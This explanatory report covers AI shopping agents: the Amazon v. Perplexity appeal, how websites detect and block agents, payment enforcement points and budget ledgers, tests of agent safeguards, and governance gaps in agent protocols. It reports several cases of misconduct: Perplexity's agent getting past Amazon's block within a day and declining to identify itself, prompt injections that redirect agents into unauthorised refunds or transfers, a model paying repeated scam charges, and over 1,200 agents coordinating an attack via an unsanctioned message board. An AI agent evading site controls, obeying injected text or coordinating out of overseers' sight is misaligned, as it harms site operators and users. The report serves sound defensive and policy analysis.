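On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who had accessed Amazon's. They took "access" to mean entering a computer system. Only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, so Perplexity's servers had not entered them.

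For this technical description, the panel drew on the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The panel found the brief consistent with how both parties described their systems (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

The panel concluded that the customer, not Perplexity or the Assistant, accessed Amazon. It reasoned that the Assistant is a tool the customer uses, and that "whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company but not the Assistant. Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions, but in the panel's view that did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

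The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity was breaking in, its customers might be committing a crime by helping. The California law defines access more broadly, but it still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so that claim also failed.

Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't establish whose tool it is. When a customer asks a locksmith to open a door, the locksmith is still the one using the drill. Eric Tung, one of the judges, raised a similar possibility at the June hearing. According to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia, he said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. The panel based its answer mainly on which machine sends the requests.

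Educated Guesswork gives reasons to doubt that test. A company could send commands to a customer's browser without being asked. The requests would come from the customer's machine, but most technologists would say the company was accessing the site. Amazon's lawyer proposed a different test at the hearing, arguing that the customer can't be the only one accessing Amazon, because the shopping stops if the connection to Perplexity is cut. This test isn't much better, because Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer, and the agent would keep working without the connection.

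A test based on who directs the agent would handle both examples better, though courts would find it harder to apply. The panel did not rule out such a test because, according to the law firm Shumaker, it did not decide whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to have entered Amazon's servers itself.

The panel also didn't decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a platform's refusal. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished Power Ventures as a case mainly about authorisation, in which the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. Power Ventures therefore still stands, and an agent's provider that is found to have accessed a site may lose even if every customer agreed.

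On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What Amazon can still do in court

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

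Those terms may be hard to use against Perplexity. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* observes that Amazon's rules on agents apply to the users who deploy them, not to companies like Perplexity. The simplest contract claim would then be against Amazon's own customers, whom it has little reason to sue. Amazon could close their accounts instead, but it would lose their business.

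Contract claims can still succeed against a company that has agreed to a website's terms. In hiQ v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, it is for the district court to decide whether Perplexity accepted Amazon's terms, though the accounts Perplexity managed in 2024 may help Amazon.

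The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, worries that people could face serious legal claims because they didn't check whether each site they visited allowed their software. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has clearly refused access. Website operators need some power to keep attackers out, but they will claim more of it than they need.

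Amazon has other possible claims, including trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, in this case servers), interference with business relationships, and violation of the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

An agent that runs on its provider's servers could also break the CFAA by making a purchase that might be lawful if the agent ran on the customer's device. Its requests would go from the provider's data centre to the shop, so the provider would find it harder to argue that only the customer had accessed the site. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects this to encourage developers to run agents through users' own browsers and devices.

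The lawsuit continues, and Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers did. The August ruling depended on what those servers do, so if Amazon can prove that they contacted Amazon's servers, the panel's reasoning would no longer fit the facts.

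### How a website recognises an agent

A site that wants to treat agents differently from people first has to tell them apart. Most methods for doing this depend on the agent's cooperation.

Many sites use a file called robots.txt to state which pages automated visitors may fetch. It was designed for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. A site can set rules for particular crawlers by name and disallow all others, but these rules are only requests that a program can ignore.

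Browsers also send a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the software. Any program can send any string. Chrome's contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" because websites used to withhold features from browsers they didn't recognise. Vivaldi, another browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's string, so it is less unusual for Comet to do the same than Amazon suggests in its complaint. But Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify the agent, so compatibility can't fully explain Perplexity's refusal.

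A cryptographic signature is harder to fake than an unsigned claim of identity. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The site can then confirm which operator sent a request and admit, limit or refuse the agent. With a registry of the kind Hadfield and colleagues propose, the site could also look up who is responsible for the agent.

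Signatures prevent one agent from posing as another, but they don't expose an agent that leaves its requests unsigned. Human shoppers' browsers don't sign their requests either, so a shop that rejected all unsigned traffic would turn away most of its customers. An agent's operator also has little reason to sign if it expects the site to use the signature to block the agent.

The site then has to look for signs that a visitor is an agent. It can block network addresses associated with unwanted traffic, but Comet's requests come from the customer's own connection, so blocking that address would also block the customer. Request limits slow down a program that copies thousands of pages, but they do little against an agent buying one kettle. The site can also look for patterns that people rarely produce, but an agent's developer can change them, and the site sometimes mistakes a person for an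 agent.

A stricter control would require the customer's device to prove what software it is running. A site could then refuse any browser it had not approved. Educated Guesswork objects to this because it would stop people from using the software they choose. A shop that used the check to keep out unidentified agents could also keep out ad blockers or unfamiliar browsers.

### Amazon blocks Muse

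On the evening of 20 September, six weeks after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Amazon began using its own software to block Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the agent, and Meta had declined. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, which they had accepted.

Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse were close to those it had given against Comet. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage. Both statements could be true, because Meta could store a password that the agent uses but can't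 read.

Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Amazon couldn't use robots.txt to block Muse because Muse had no user-agent name to list. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised it in some other way. Manic goes too far in calling the CFAA "gone", because the ruling left open what happens when an agent's provider contacts a site directly.

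The shop decided whether to admit Muse. It set the rule in its terms and enforced it with detection software, and neither the customers' permission nor a shared protocol changed the result. The Ninth Circuit had made one legal remedy much less likely to succeed against an agent built like Comet, but it had not given agents a right to enter Amazon's store.

Without a court order, Amazon depends more on its software to block agents. In August 2025, Perplexity got past the block in less than a day, and Amazon then had to investigate and start again. A court order would have put Perplexity at risk of penalties for trying. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, so it may soon have more agents to detect.

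## How controls check an action before it goes through

Once an agent is inside a shop or has access to its principal's bank account, software may still check each action it requests separately. An enforcement point is the place in a system where software checks a requested action against the rules and allows or refuses it. It sits between the agent's request, such as "pay this supplier $40", and the tool that would make the payment.

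*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes at least six places to put an enforcement point. A check close to the model can use the task and the agent's earlier steps, but the agent may have another route to the tool that bypasses the check. A check close to the resource, such as on a bank's server, is harder to get around, but the server has little information about why the agent is requesting the transfer.

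### From request to decision

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for such checks. The passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. The paper's example passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. When the agent requests a payment, the enforcement point receives the passport along with the amount, currency and other payment details.

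A general version of the check looks like this:

```
check(request, credential, rules, ledger):
    signature on credential is invalid          -> REFUSE
    credential is past its expiry date          -> REFUSE
    credential is on the revocation list        -> REFUSE
    request.action is outside credential.scope  -> REFUSE
    request.payee is not an allowed payee       -> REFUSE
    request.amount exceeds the payment limit    -> REFUSE
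    rules require approval, and none is on file -> ASK A PERSON
    ledger cannot reserve request.amount        -> REFUSE
    otherwise                                   -> ALLOW
```

Whatever the outcome, the software signs a record of the agent, the request, the decision and the time. If it refuses a request, it gives a reason, so the agent can explain the refusal to the user or try something the rules allow. If a person approves a request, the software should repeat the whole check, because the credential may have expired while the request was waiting.

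The Open Agent Passport refuses a request if a test can't run, for example because the policy is missing. No language model takes part in the decision, so talking the agent into a bad payment doesn't change the result of the check. Uchibeke measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. In the March 2026 version, referring a request to a human was specified but not implemented. That version also judged each request separately, so a series of permitted payments could add up to more than the principal meant to allow.

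### Two helpers and one budget

Suppose an agent with a $100 budget gives two helpers limits of $60 each. Each limit is within the agent's own, as attenuation requires, but together the helpers can spend $120. The last test in the pseudocode prevents this by using a shared ledger. If *B* is the budget, *S* the amount already spent and *R* the amount reserved for payments under way, the ledger accepts a new payment *a* only if

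*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *B*.

| Event | Test | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper 1 asks to pay $60 | 0 + 0 + 60 ≤ 100, allow | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Helper 2 asks to pay $60 | 0 + 60 + 60 > 100, refuse | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Helper 2 asks to pay $40 | 0 + 60 + 40 ≤ 100, allow | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Helper 1's payment settles at $55 | None | $55 | $40 | $5 |

The ledger has to test and reserve in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass before either one changes the total.

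Lost messages can also cause overspending, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Say helper 1 sends its $60 payment and no reply comes back. If the ledger times out and frees the $60, helper 2 can spend it, and helper 1's payment may still go through, bringing the total to $120 again. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is authenticated evidence that the payment happened or never will. The drawback is that some unspent money can stay locked indefinitely.

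The ledger also requires a message and a reply for every payment, and a helper that loses contact with it can't spend anything. The alternative is to divide the money in advance. With $50 each, the helpers can work without contacting anyone, but neither can buy a $60 item, even if the other has spent nothing. Zhu and Wang prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, because if both helpers can spend the same dollar while out of contact, they might both spend it.

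Zhu and Wang cite an earlier catalogue of 63 budget overruns in live systems. AP2's running totals track spending better than the goods bought. According to *ActWithin* (2026), the product limits in an AP2 mandate don't by themselves split one shopping list across several checkouts.

### Human approval, caps and escrow

Before each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). OpenAI keeps a record of what the user allowed, and the payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop ever has the real card details. OpenAI used a similar safeguard in its earlier *Delegated Payment Spec*, under which the payment details it passes to a merchant's payment company work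 only once.

A person who approves each purchase can notice problems that no rule covers, such as an ugly shirt. But Wagman argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button", and that this safeguard shouldn't last. OpenAI also expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period.

Software can enforce a spending cap without a person present. *APEX* (2026) tested one on agents that paid for access to online services. Adding a spending policy cut the total spent from $550 to $400, but the share of successful requests also fell, from 66.7% to 52.8%. Some test requests were deliberate attempts to overspend or make invalid payments, so not all of that drop was lost legitimate work.

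In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer has what it paid for, much like the intermediary in the NetBill example. Zhu and Wang discuss EpochX, an agent marketplace that locks the reward for a task until the work is accepted. This protects a buyer from paying for nothing, but someone still has to decide whether the work is acceptable.

### x402, ERC-8004 and attested hardware

x402 is a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. It uses a long-neglected web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". A typical payment goes as follows:

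1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency), and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server, or a service working for it, verifies the signature, the amount and the available funds. It settles the payment on a blockchain and sends the data.

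These tests mainly protect the seller. They check that the payment is good, but not that the agent's principal wanted the data or would have accepted the price. A buyer who wants to enforce a budget has to do so in the wallet, before it signs the payment.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, helps an agent decide whom to deal with. It defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The reputation registry holds feedback that clients post on agents they have used. The validation registry lets an agent ask a validator to check a particular piece of work, and the validator posts a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the work or verify a mathematical proof that the agent ran the right program.

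The registries don't block anything themselves. A buyer could program its enforcement point to allow payments only to agents with validation scores above 80, but the buyer has to choose the threshold and decide which validators to trust. Feedback can also be false, and false feedback recorded on a blockchain is permanent.

All these checks depend on the right software having run. Attested hardware can provide evidence of that by sealing off part of a computer and signing a statement that identifies the program inside. Uchibeke mentions a system called Proof-of-Guardrail, which uses this method to prove that a check was carried out, though not that the check's limit was well chosen.

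### The authority stack

An enforcement point can receive a request that has already passed through several agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example from a state revenue department. One agent reads citizens' complaints, a second drafts the responses, and a third updates records and pays refunds of up to 5,000 rupees. The agents mistake text in a citizen's attachment for an instruction to pay a refund, and the third agent can pay it.

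To prevent this, Darapaneni and colleagues describe an authority stack with five layers: the agent's identity, the data it may read, what it may infer, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They set out six invariants, conditions that must always hold:

1. A model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action are separate events, each with its own control.
2. Every agent has a verifiable identity and no more authority than whoever delegated to it.
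3. Every action passes an enforcement point, which tests it against the authority of the agent that is acting, not of whoever asked.
4. Every handoff between agents narrows authority or leaves it unchanged, preserves the context accurately and goes on record.
5. Messages and stored memories carry a record of where they came from.
6. Every repeating process has a budget for steps, money and time, and a breaker that can stop it.

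In the worked example, the second agent asks the third to pay the refund. The second agent has no right to make payments, so it can't pass that right on, and the software removes it from the handoff. The record also shows that the instruction came from retrieved content, not from an official. But the same rule would stop a legitimate refund that reached the third agent by this route. To keep paying refunds automatically, the department would need an official to give the third agent that right in some other way.

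Darapaneni and colleagues also estimate how much the controls reduce the risk of unauthorized actions. Suppose an agent asks for too much authority with probability *ε* at each handoff. Without controls, the chance that the final action exceeds the original authority after *k* handoffs is 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>, or 48.7% when *ε* is 8% and there are eight handoffs. If a check at each handoff catches 95% of these expansions, the chance falls to 3.16%, and an enforcement point that catches 90% of the remainder lowers it to 0.32%. The inputs are illustrative, and the model assumes that handoffs fail independently, which may not hold if one attacker affects several of them. The controls also don't stop agents from gradually reinterpreting the goal while staying within their authority, which happens in 34% of eight-handoff tasks in the same model.

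### What the tests found

Telling an agent the rules prevents many violations but not all. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to produce violations. The model made forbidden calls in 98.5% of them when it hadn't been given the policy and in 14.77% when it had. A second model, trained to judge proposed calls, reduced the rate to 8.22%. The comparison isn't exact, because the second model judged fixed proposals that the first could have revised.

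Three other studies tested checks outside the agent:

- Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, turned written company policies into fixed rules. They tested the rules on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers try to redirect an agent.
- Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, had a language model write new rules for each task, using only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks.
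- Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest against a simulated bank. The replay covered 14 models, with and without a passport check.

| Test | What it counted | Without the check | With the check | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Record-changing calls that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | Success kept or improved |
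| Yu and colleagues, shop | Record-changing calls that broke policy | 30.8% | 6.9% | Success kept or improved |
| Yu and colleagues, banking | Attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% completed before, 70.8% after |
| Tiffany and colleagues, AgentDojo | Attacks open to a hijacked agent | 100% | 4.8–6.8% | 1 to 5 fewer completed out of 97 |
| Tiffany and colleagues, Toolathlon | Attacks open to a hijacked agent | 100% | 15–37.5% | 43 of 80 runs succeeded, against 45 |
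| Uchibeke, payments | Runs with a transfer to a forbidden recipient | 0.18% | 0% | Not measured |

The rows aren't comparable. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the rules left the attacker any way to succeed, which is why the figure without a check is 100%. Uchibeke counted how often models actually paid a forbidden recipient. This was rare even without the check, happening 140 times in 76,842 runs, and it never happened in the 69,297 runs with the check.

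That zero is informative because the check let 25,370 payments through. The March paper also reports that attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under one policy and 0% under a stricter one, but this is much weaker evidence because the stricter policy allowed no payments at all. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check. Half of the forbidden transfers came from only two of the 790 contest sessions, so the 140 cases are far from independent.

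With the check, the airline agent broke fewer rules while doing almost as much permitted work. Its record-changing calls fell from 353 to 116, but almost all of the missing calls were violations. Compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113, and in the shop they rose from 423 to 542. The size of the airline improvement depends on how one reads the airline's policy on customer confirmation. Under a looser reading, 36.8% of the calls made without the check broke the rules, rather than 66.3%.

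### What the checks cost

In the banking test, the share of completed tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points, but there were only 16 tasks, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. Completion can fall because the rules block some legitimate payments. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The rules allow payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before, which keeps money from going to an attacker's account but also blocks the real bill, because its payee appears only in the file.

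Yu and colleagues ran the same banking tasks with Progent, which writes its rules from each user's request. It let 5.6% of attacks through and completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Most of the successful attacks involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name an account, so rules based on them can't specify which account is the right one. A company-wide rule blocks more of these attacks, but it also refuses some payments the customer wants.

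Checks can also help agents complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking a forbidden change can save a task the change would have ruined. Yu and colleagues report that the paper's four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Writing rules for each task takes time. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without any policy. Fixed rules avoid this delay, but a mistake in one affects every later task. In *NOMOS*, a language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed to authenticate anyone. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the model's proposed airline rules because they could not have worked as written.

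### What a check can't test

More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien did not prevent depended on questions of meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarised a document. A fixed rule can check who receives the email but not whether the summary is faithful. Tiffany and colleagues used a language model for some of these questions, but they assumed an attacker could mislead it and counted those attacks as successes.

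Other failures are easy to detect with the right records. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), 112 of the 141 recorded scams involved sellers charging twice for the same item or asking more than the listed price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again all nine times a seller asked it to rebuy data it already had, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. A budget cap alone would have allowed any repeat payment that fit within it. To block these scams, a control needs a rule against repeat charges, a store of past receipts to check for them, and access to the price list to catch inflated prices.

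*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the location of an enforcement point determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. In ChatGPT Wallet, the software checks only whether the user approved the action, and the user decides based on what the screen shows.

Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the limit, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. An enforcement point could refuse the flights only if someone had written the family's dates into the rules and the booking request included the travel dates.

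## What the protocols leave undecided, and who writes them

An enforcement point applies rules that somebody has already chosen. When one person gives one agent a budget, it is obvious who chose them. It is less obvious when five agents from different companies have to reach a decision together. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined whether the protocols that connect agents give them any way to do this. They read the specifications of five protocols as they stood in June 2026:

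- MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data.
- A2A lets an agent find another agent and hand it a task. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its skills and address.
- The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), from IBM Research, defines message types for negotiating, such as propose, reject and counter. It has nothing to do with OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which has the same initials.
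- The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) routes messages between agents without a central registry.
- ERC-8004 is the Ethereum proposal with registries for identity, reputation and validation.

### Six functions, five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro list six functions that they think a self-governing group of agents needs. A protocol earns two points for a function if its specification defines everything the function requires, one point if it covers part of it, and none if it has nothing relevant. The maximum score is 12.

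| Function | What the specification must define | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join, leave and receive roles | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliberation | Structured argument, with turns, challenges and replies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voting | How to combine preferences, with a quorum and rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preserved dissent | That minority views stay in the record of the decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
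| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log that allows someone to reconstruct the decision | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No protocol received full marks for any function, and 24 of the 30 scores are zero. The partial scores are for features that serve another purpose. For example, ERC-8004 gets its audit point because blockchain records are hard to alter, and ACP gets its deliberation point for bargaining between two parties.

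Kang and Diponegoro illustrate the gap with an example in which five agents decide whether a planned computer system meets a company's compliance rules. A moderator admits a security reviewer as the sceptic. The reviewer challenges a claim because nobody has shown that the system encrypts stored data. The agents then cast sealed votes on a numerical scale, and the reviewer's dissent is entered in the log. If the agents' average confidence is below 0.6, the decision goes to the vice president of engineering. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later changes are detectable.

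A2A could carry all of these messages as task messages, and MCP could carry them as tool calls. But software that implements only A2A or MCP would treat a vote as ordinary text. It would not check who was entitled to vote, or keep the ballots sealed until everyone had voted.

### What the scores measure

The scores cover only what each specification encodes, and Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that people can build working governance on top of a protocol that scores zero. Amazon's AgentCore, one of their examples, is a service for running companies' agents that adds its own authorisation system and audit logs. It still has no voting, but a company that uses it has more of an audit trail than one would expect from A2A's score of zero.

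Some scores are also debatable. MCP gets an audit point because its sessions keep track of the connection and its tools return structured responses. A2A gets none, although one of its official extensions adds identifiers for tracing a task across systems. MCP also lets a server request input from the user partway through a job, but Kang and Diponegoro don't count this as escalation because MCP has no rule for sending a risky or uncertain group decision to a person. A more generous reader could give both MCP and A2A a second point, so the ranking means little, but no reasonable rescoring would bring any of the five protocols close to 12.

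The choice of functions matters more than the scoring. Kang and Diponegoro draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, *Robert's Rules of Order* (a manual for running meetings) and Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, along with standards and laws such as the EU AI Act. They note that their organisational theory is Western. The theory also describes something much like a committee, but most of what agents do in shops doesn't involve group decisions. The person who wanted a shirt for under $30 had already decided what their agent could do, and would not have wanted the shop's agent to have a say in it.

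The list also has no separate item for settling a dispute between two parties, penalising one of them or compensating the other. Kang and Diponegoro treat enforcing norms as part of deliberation and voting, and leave payment to another layer. A protocol could therefore score 12 out of 12 without determining who pays for the unwanted shirt.

Keeping a protocol thin has advantages, because each organization can set its own rules. Directors can vote by email although the email standards don't define a quorum, because each company sets its own. A hospital and a clothes shop would want to call in a person at different points, and a threshold built into a protocol they both used would be hard for either to change. But developers then have to build voting and logging separately for every application, and an auditor has to learn each version. Shared message formats would fix that, but someone in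 the company would still have to choose the 0.6 and name the vice president.

Agents can also communicate outside the protocols. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises an investigation by the AI evaluator METR into the attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. Voting rules in A2A would not have affected that board.

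### Extensions or a new layer

Kang and Diponegoro distinguish gaps that a protocol's extensions could fill from gaps that would need a new layer of software above it. A2A is the easiest to extend. Version 1.0.1, from May 2026, lets developers add new kinds of data, requirements and methods, and also state machines, which define the order in which steps may happen. In principle, all six functions could be A2A extensions. But none of the four official example extensions deals with governance, and Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one that did.

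MCP would be harder to adapt. In MCP, an agent calls tools on a server, so agents governing themselves as a group would each have to act as caller and server at once. MCP also doesn't keep the lasting record of the group that its members would need. ERC-8004 could add a registry for debates, but blockchain transactions are too slow and expensive for agents arguing in real time.

Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governance is a "missing architectural layer" rather than a missing feature. That conclusion fits MCP better than A2A, because they say A2A could support all six functions as extensions. Such extensions may be lacking simply because few developers want their agents to hold votes.

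The protocols are also changing. ERC-8004 added reputation about six months after researchers identified it as a gap, whereas MCP's changes up to June 2025 included requests for user input but nothing on governance. Kang and Diponegoro estimated in mid-2026 that extensions, particularly to A2A, could narrow the gap significantly within six to 12 months. Their scores therefore describe the June versions, and that period has only just begun.

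### Companies write most of the standards

Anthropic, Google and IBM each started one of the five protocols. Google has since given A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, so Google no longer owns the specification, which its competitors' agents also use. Companies also lead the FIDO Alliance's work on payments.

Alan Chan, lead author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies can do most of this work because they have incentives to do it. People prefer agents they can control, so companies have a reason to build spending limits, previews and undo functions. Agents are also more useful if they can deal with websites and each other, which gives companies a reason to agree on common protocols. Chan suggests that the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World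 Wide Web Consortium could standardise these protocols, since many would extend existing internet standards.

The incentives are weaker for risks that affect a whole economy. Chan imagines several businesses that manage their stock with an agent from the same AI company. An attacker plants one prompt injection on a supplier's website and hijacks all their agents. Companies could guard against this by pooling anonymised data on agents' behaviour, or by building circuit breakers that suspend agents in an emergency. But few customers choose an agent for its effect on everyone else, and competitors may be reluctant to share data. The US government standardised circuit breakers for stock markets only after the 1987 crash, and created a council to monitor risks across the financial system only after the 2008 crisis.

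Letting others verify official IDs is the only task Chan finds that clearly needs a government. A business might want its agent to prove the firm's identity to a supplier, and the supplier's software can check an official ID only if the government provides a way to do so, such as a public key. For other tasks, he would have governments monitor whether the infrastructure is secure, treats all agents fairly and works across companies. For example, consumer protection agencies could test new agents. If the private sector failed to provide the infrastructure, governments could bring companies together to develop standards, regulate them, or set up institutions to provide it. He is wary of governments doing more now, partly because they may lack the technical skill and people may fear surveillance.

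Chan's case is strongest on security, where private companies championed HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, even though doing so brought them no obvious immediate return. His case is weaker on access, where he expects websites to admit agents that do something useful, such as making purchases. Amazon blocked Muse even though Amazon's customers wanted to use it to buy things, and a shop that sells advertising has a reason to prefer human visitors. Chan does say that favouritism among agents may need monitoring.

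Wagman partly agrees with Chan. She thinks private standards suit identity, credentials and payment flows, because everyone benefits when systems work together. But she calls them "structurally weak on liability", because each company helping to write them would prefer the loss to fall on another. If an agent misreads an instruction, the loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company.

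One of Wagman's own examples complicates this. When the card industry introduced chips, it made whichever party had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. She credits this industry liability rule with giving companies a strong incentive to upgrade. But merchants and banks already depended on the card networks and had to accept their rules. No company has comparable power over agent makers, shops and payment services together, so a private agreement on liability for agents' mistakes looks harder to reach.

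Chan and Wagman disagree less than they first appear to, because Chan mainly asks who will build the tools, while Wagman asks who will allocate the losses when the tools work as designed. Chan also accepts that companies' interests can diverge from users', and cites regulation that made it easier for cardholders to dispute fraudulent charges.

### What NIST does

The US government's standards work is close to what Chan recommends. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, NIST promises support for industry-led standards and community-maintained open-source protocols, as well as research on agents' security and identity. The National Science Foundation also invests in open-source protocols. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency holds meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards,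 and produces voluntary guidelines. None of this lets NIST require Amazon to admit an agent or Google to change A2A.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, included questions for companies about what support they were seeing for MCP and how existing identity standards might need to change. In a later post based on the replies, NIST observed that many of the problems had troubled identity systems for decades.

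### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress would give the government a much larger role. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and it is pending in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would give users a right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on large online platforms. It defines this agent as software that a user has expressly authorised to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform counts as large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair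 and non-discriminatory terms.

Under the draft, a platform like Amazon could still refuse an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud, failed the platform's own security standards, or came from a provider not registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But it would have to report each refusal to the FTC and tell the provider the reason. The provider would have time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days) and could appeal to the FTC, which could order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary. Amazon currently decides alone whether to let Muse in. Under the draft, a regulator would make the final decision in such cases, subject to the courts, and Amazon's software would carry it out.

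But Muse might not benefit from the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and interact with a platform as the user. The bill is written as if agents will use a separate interface, so it is unclear whether Amazon could keep blocking agents on its ordinary pages if it offered them that interface.

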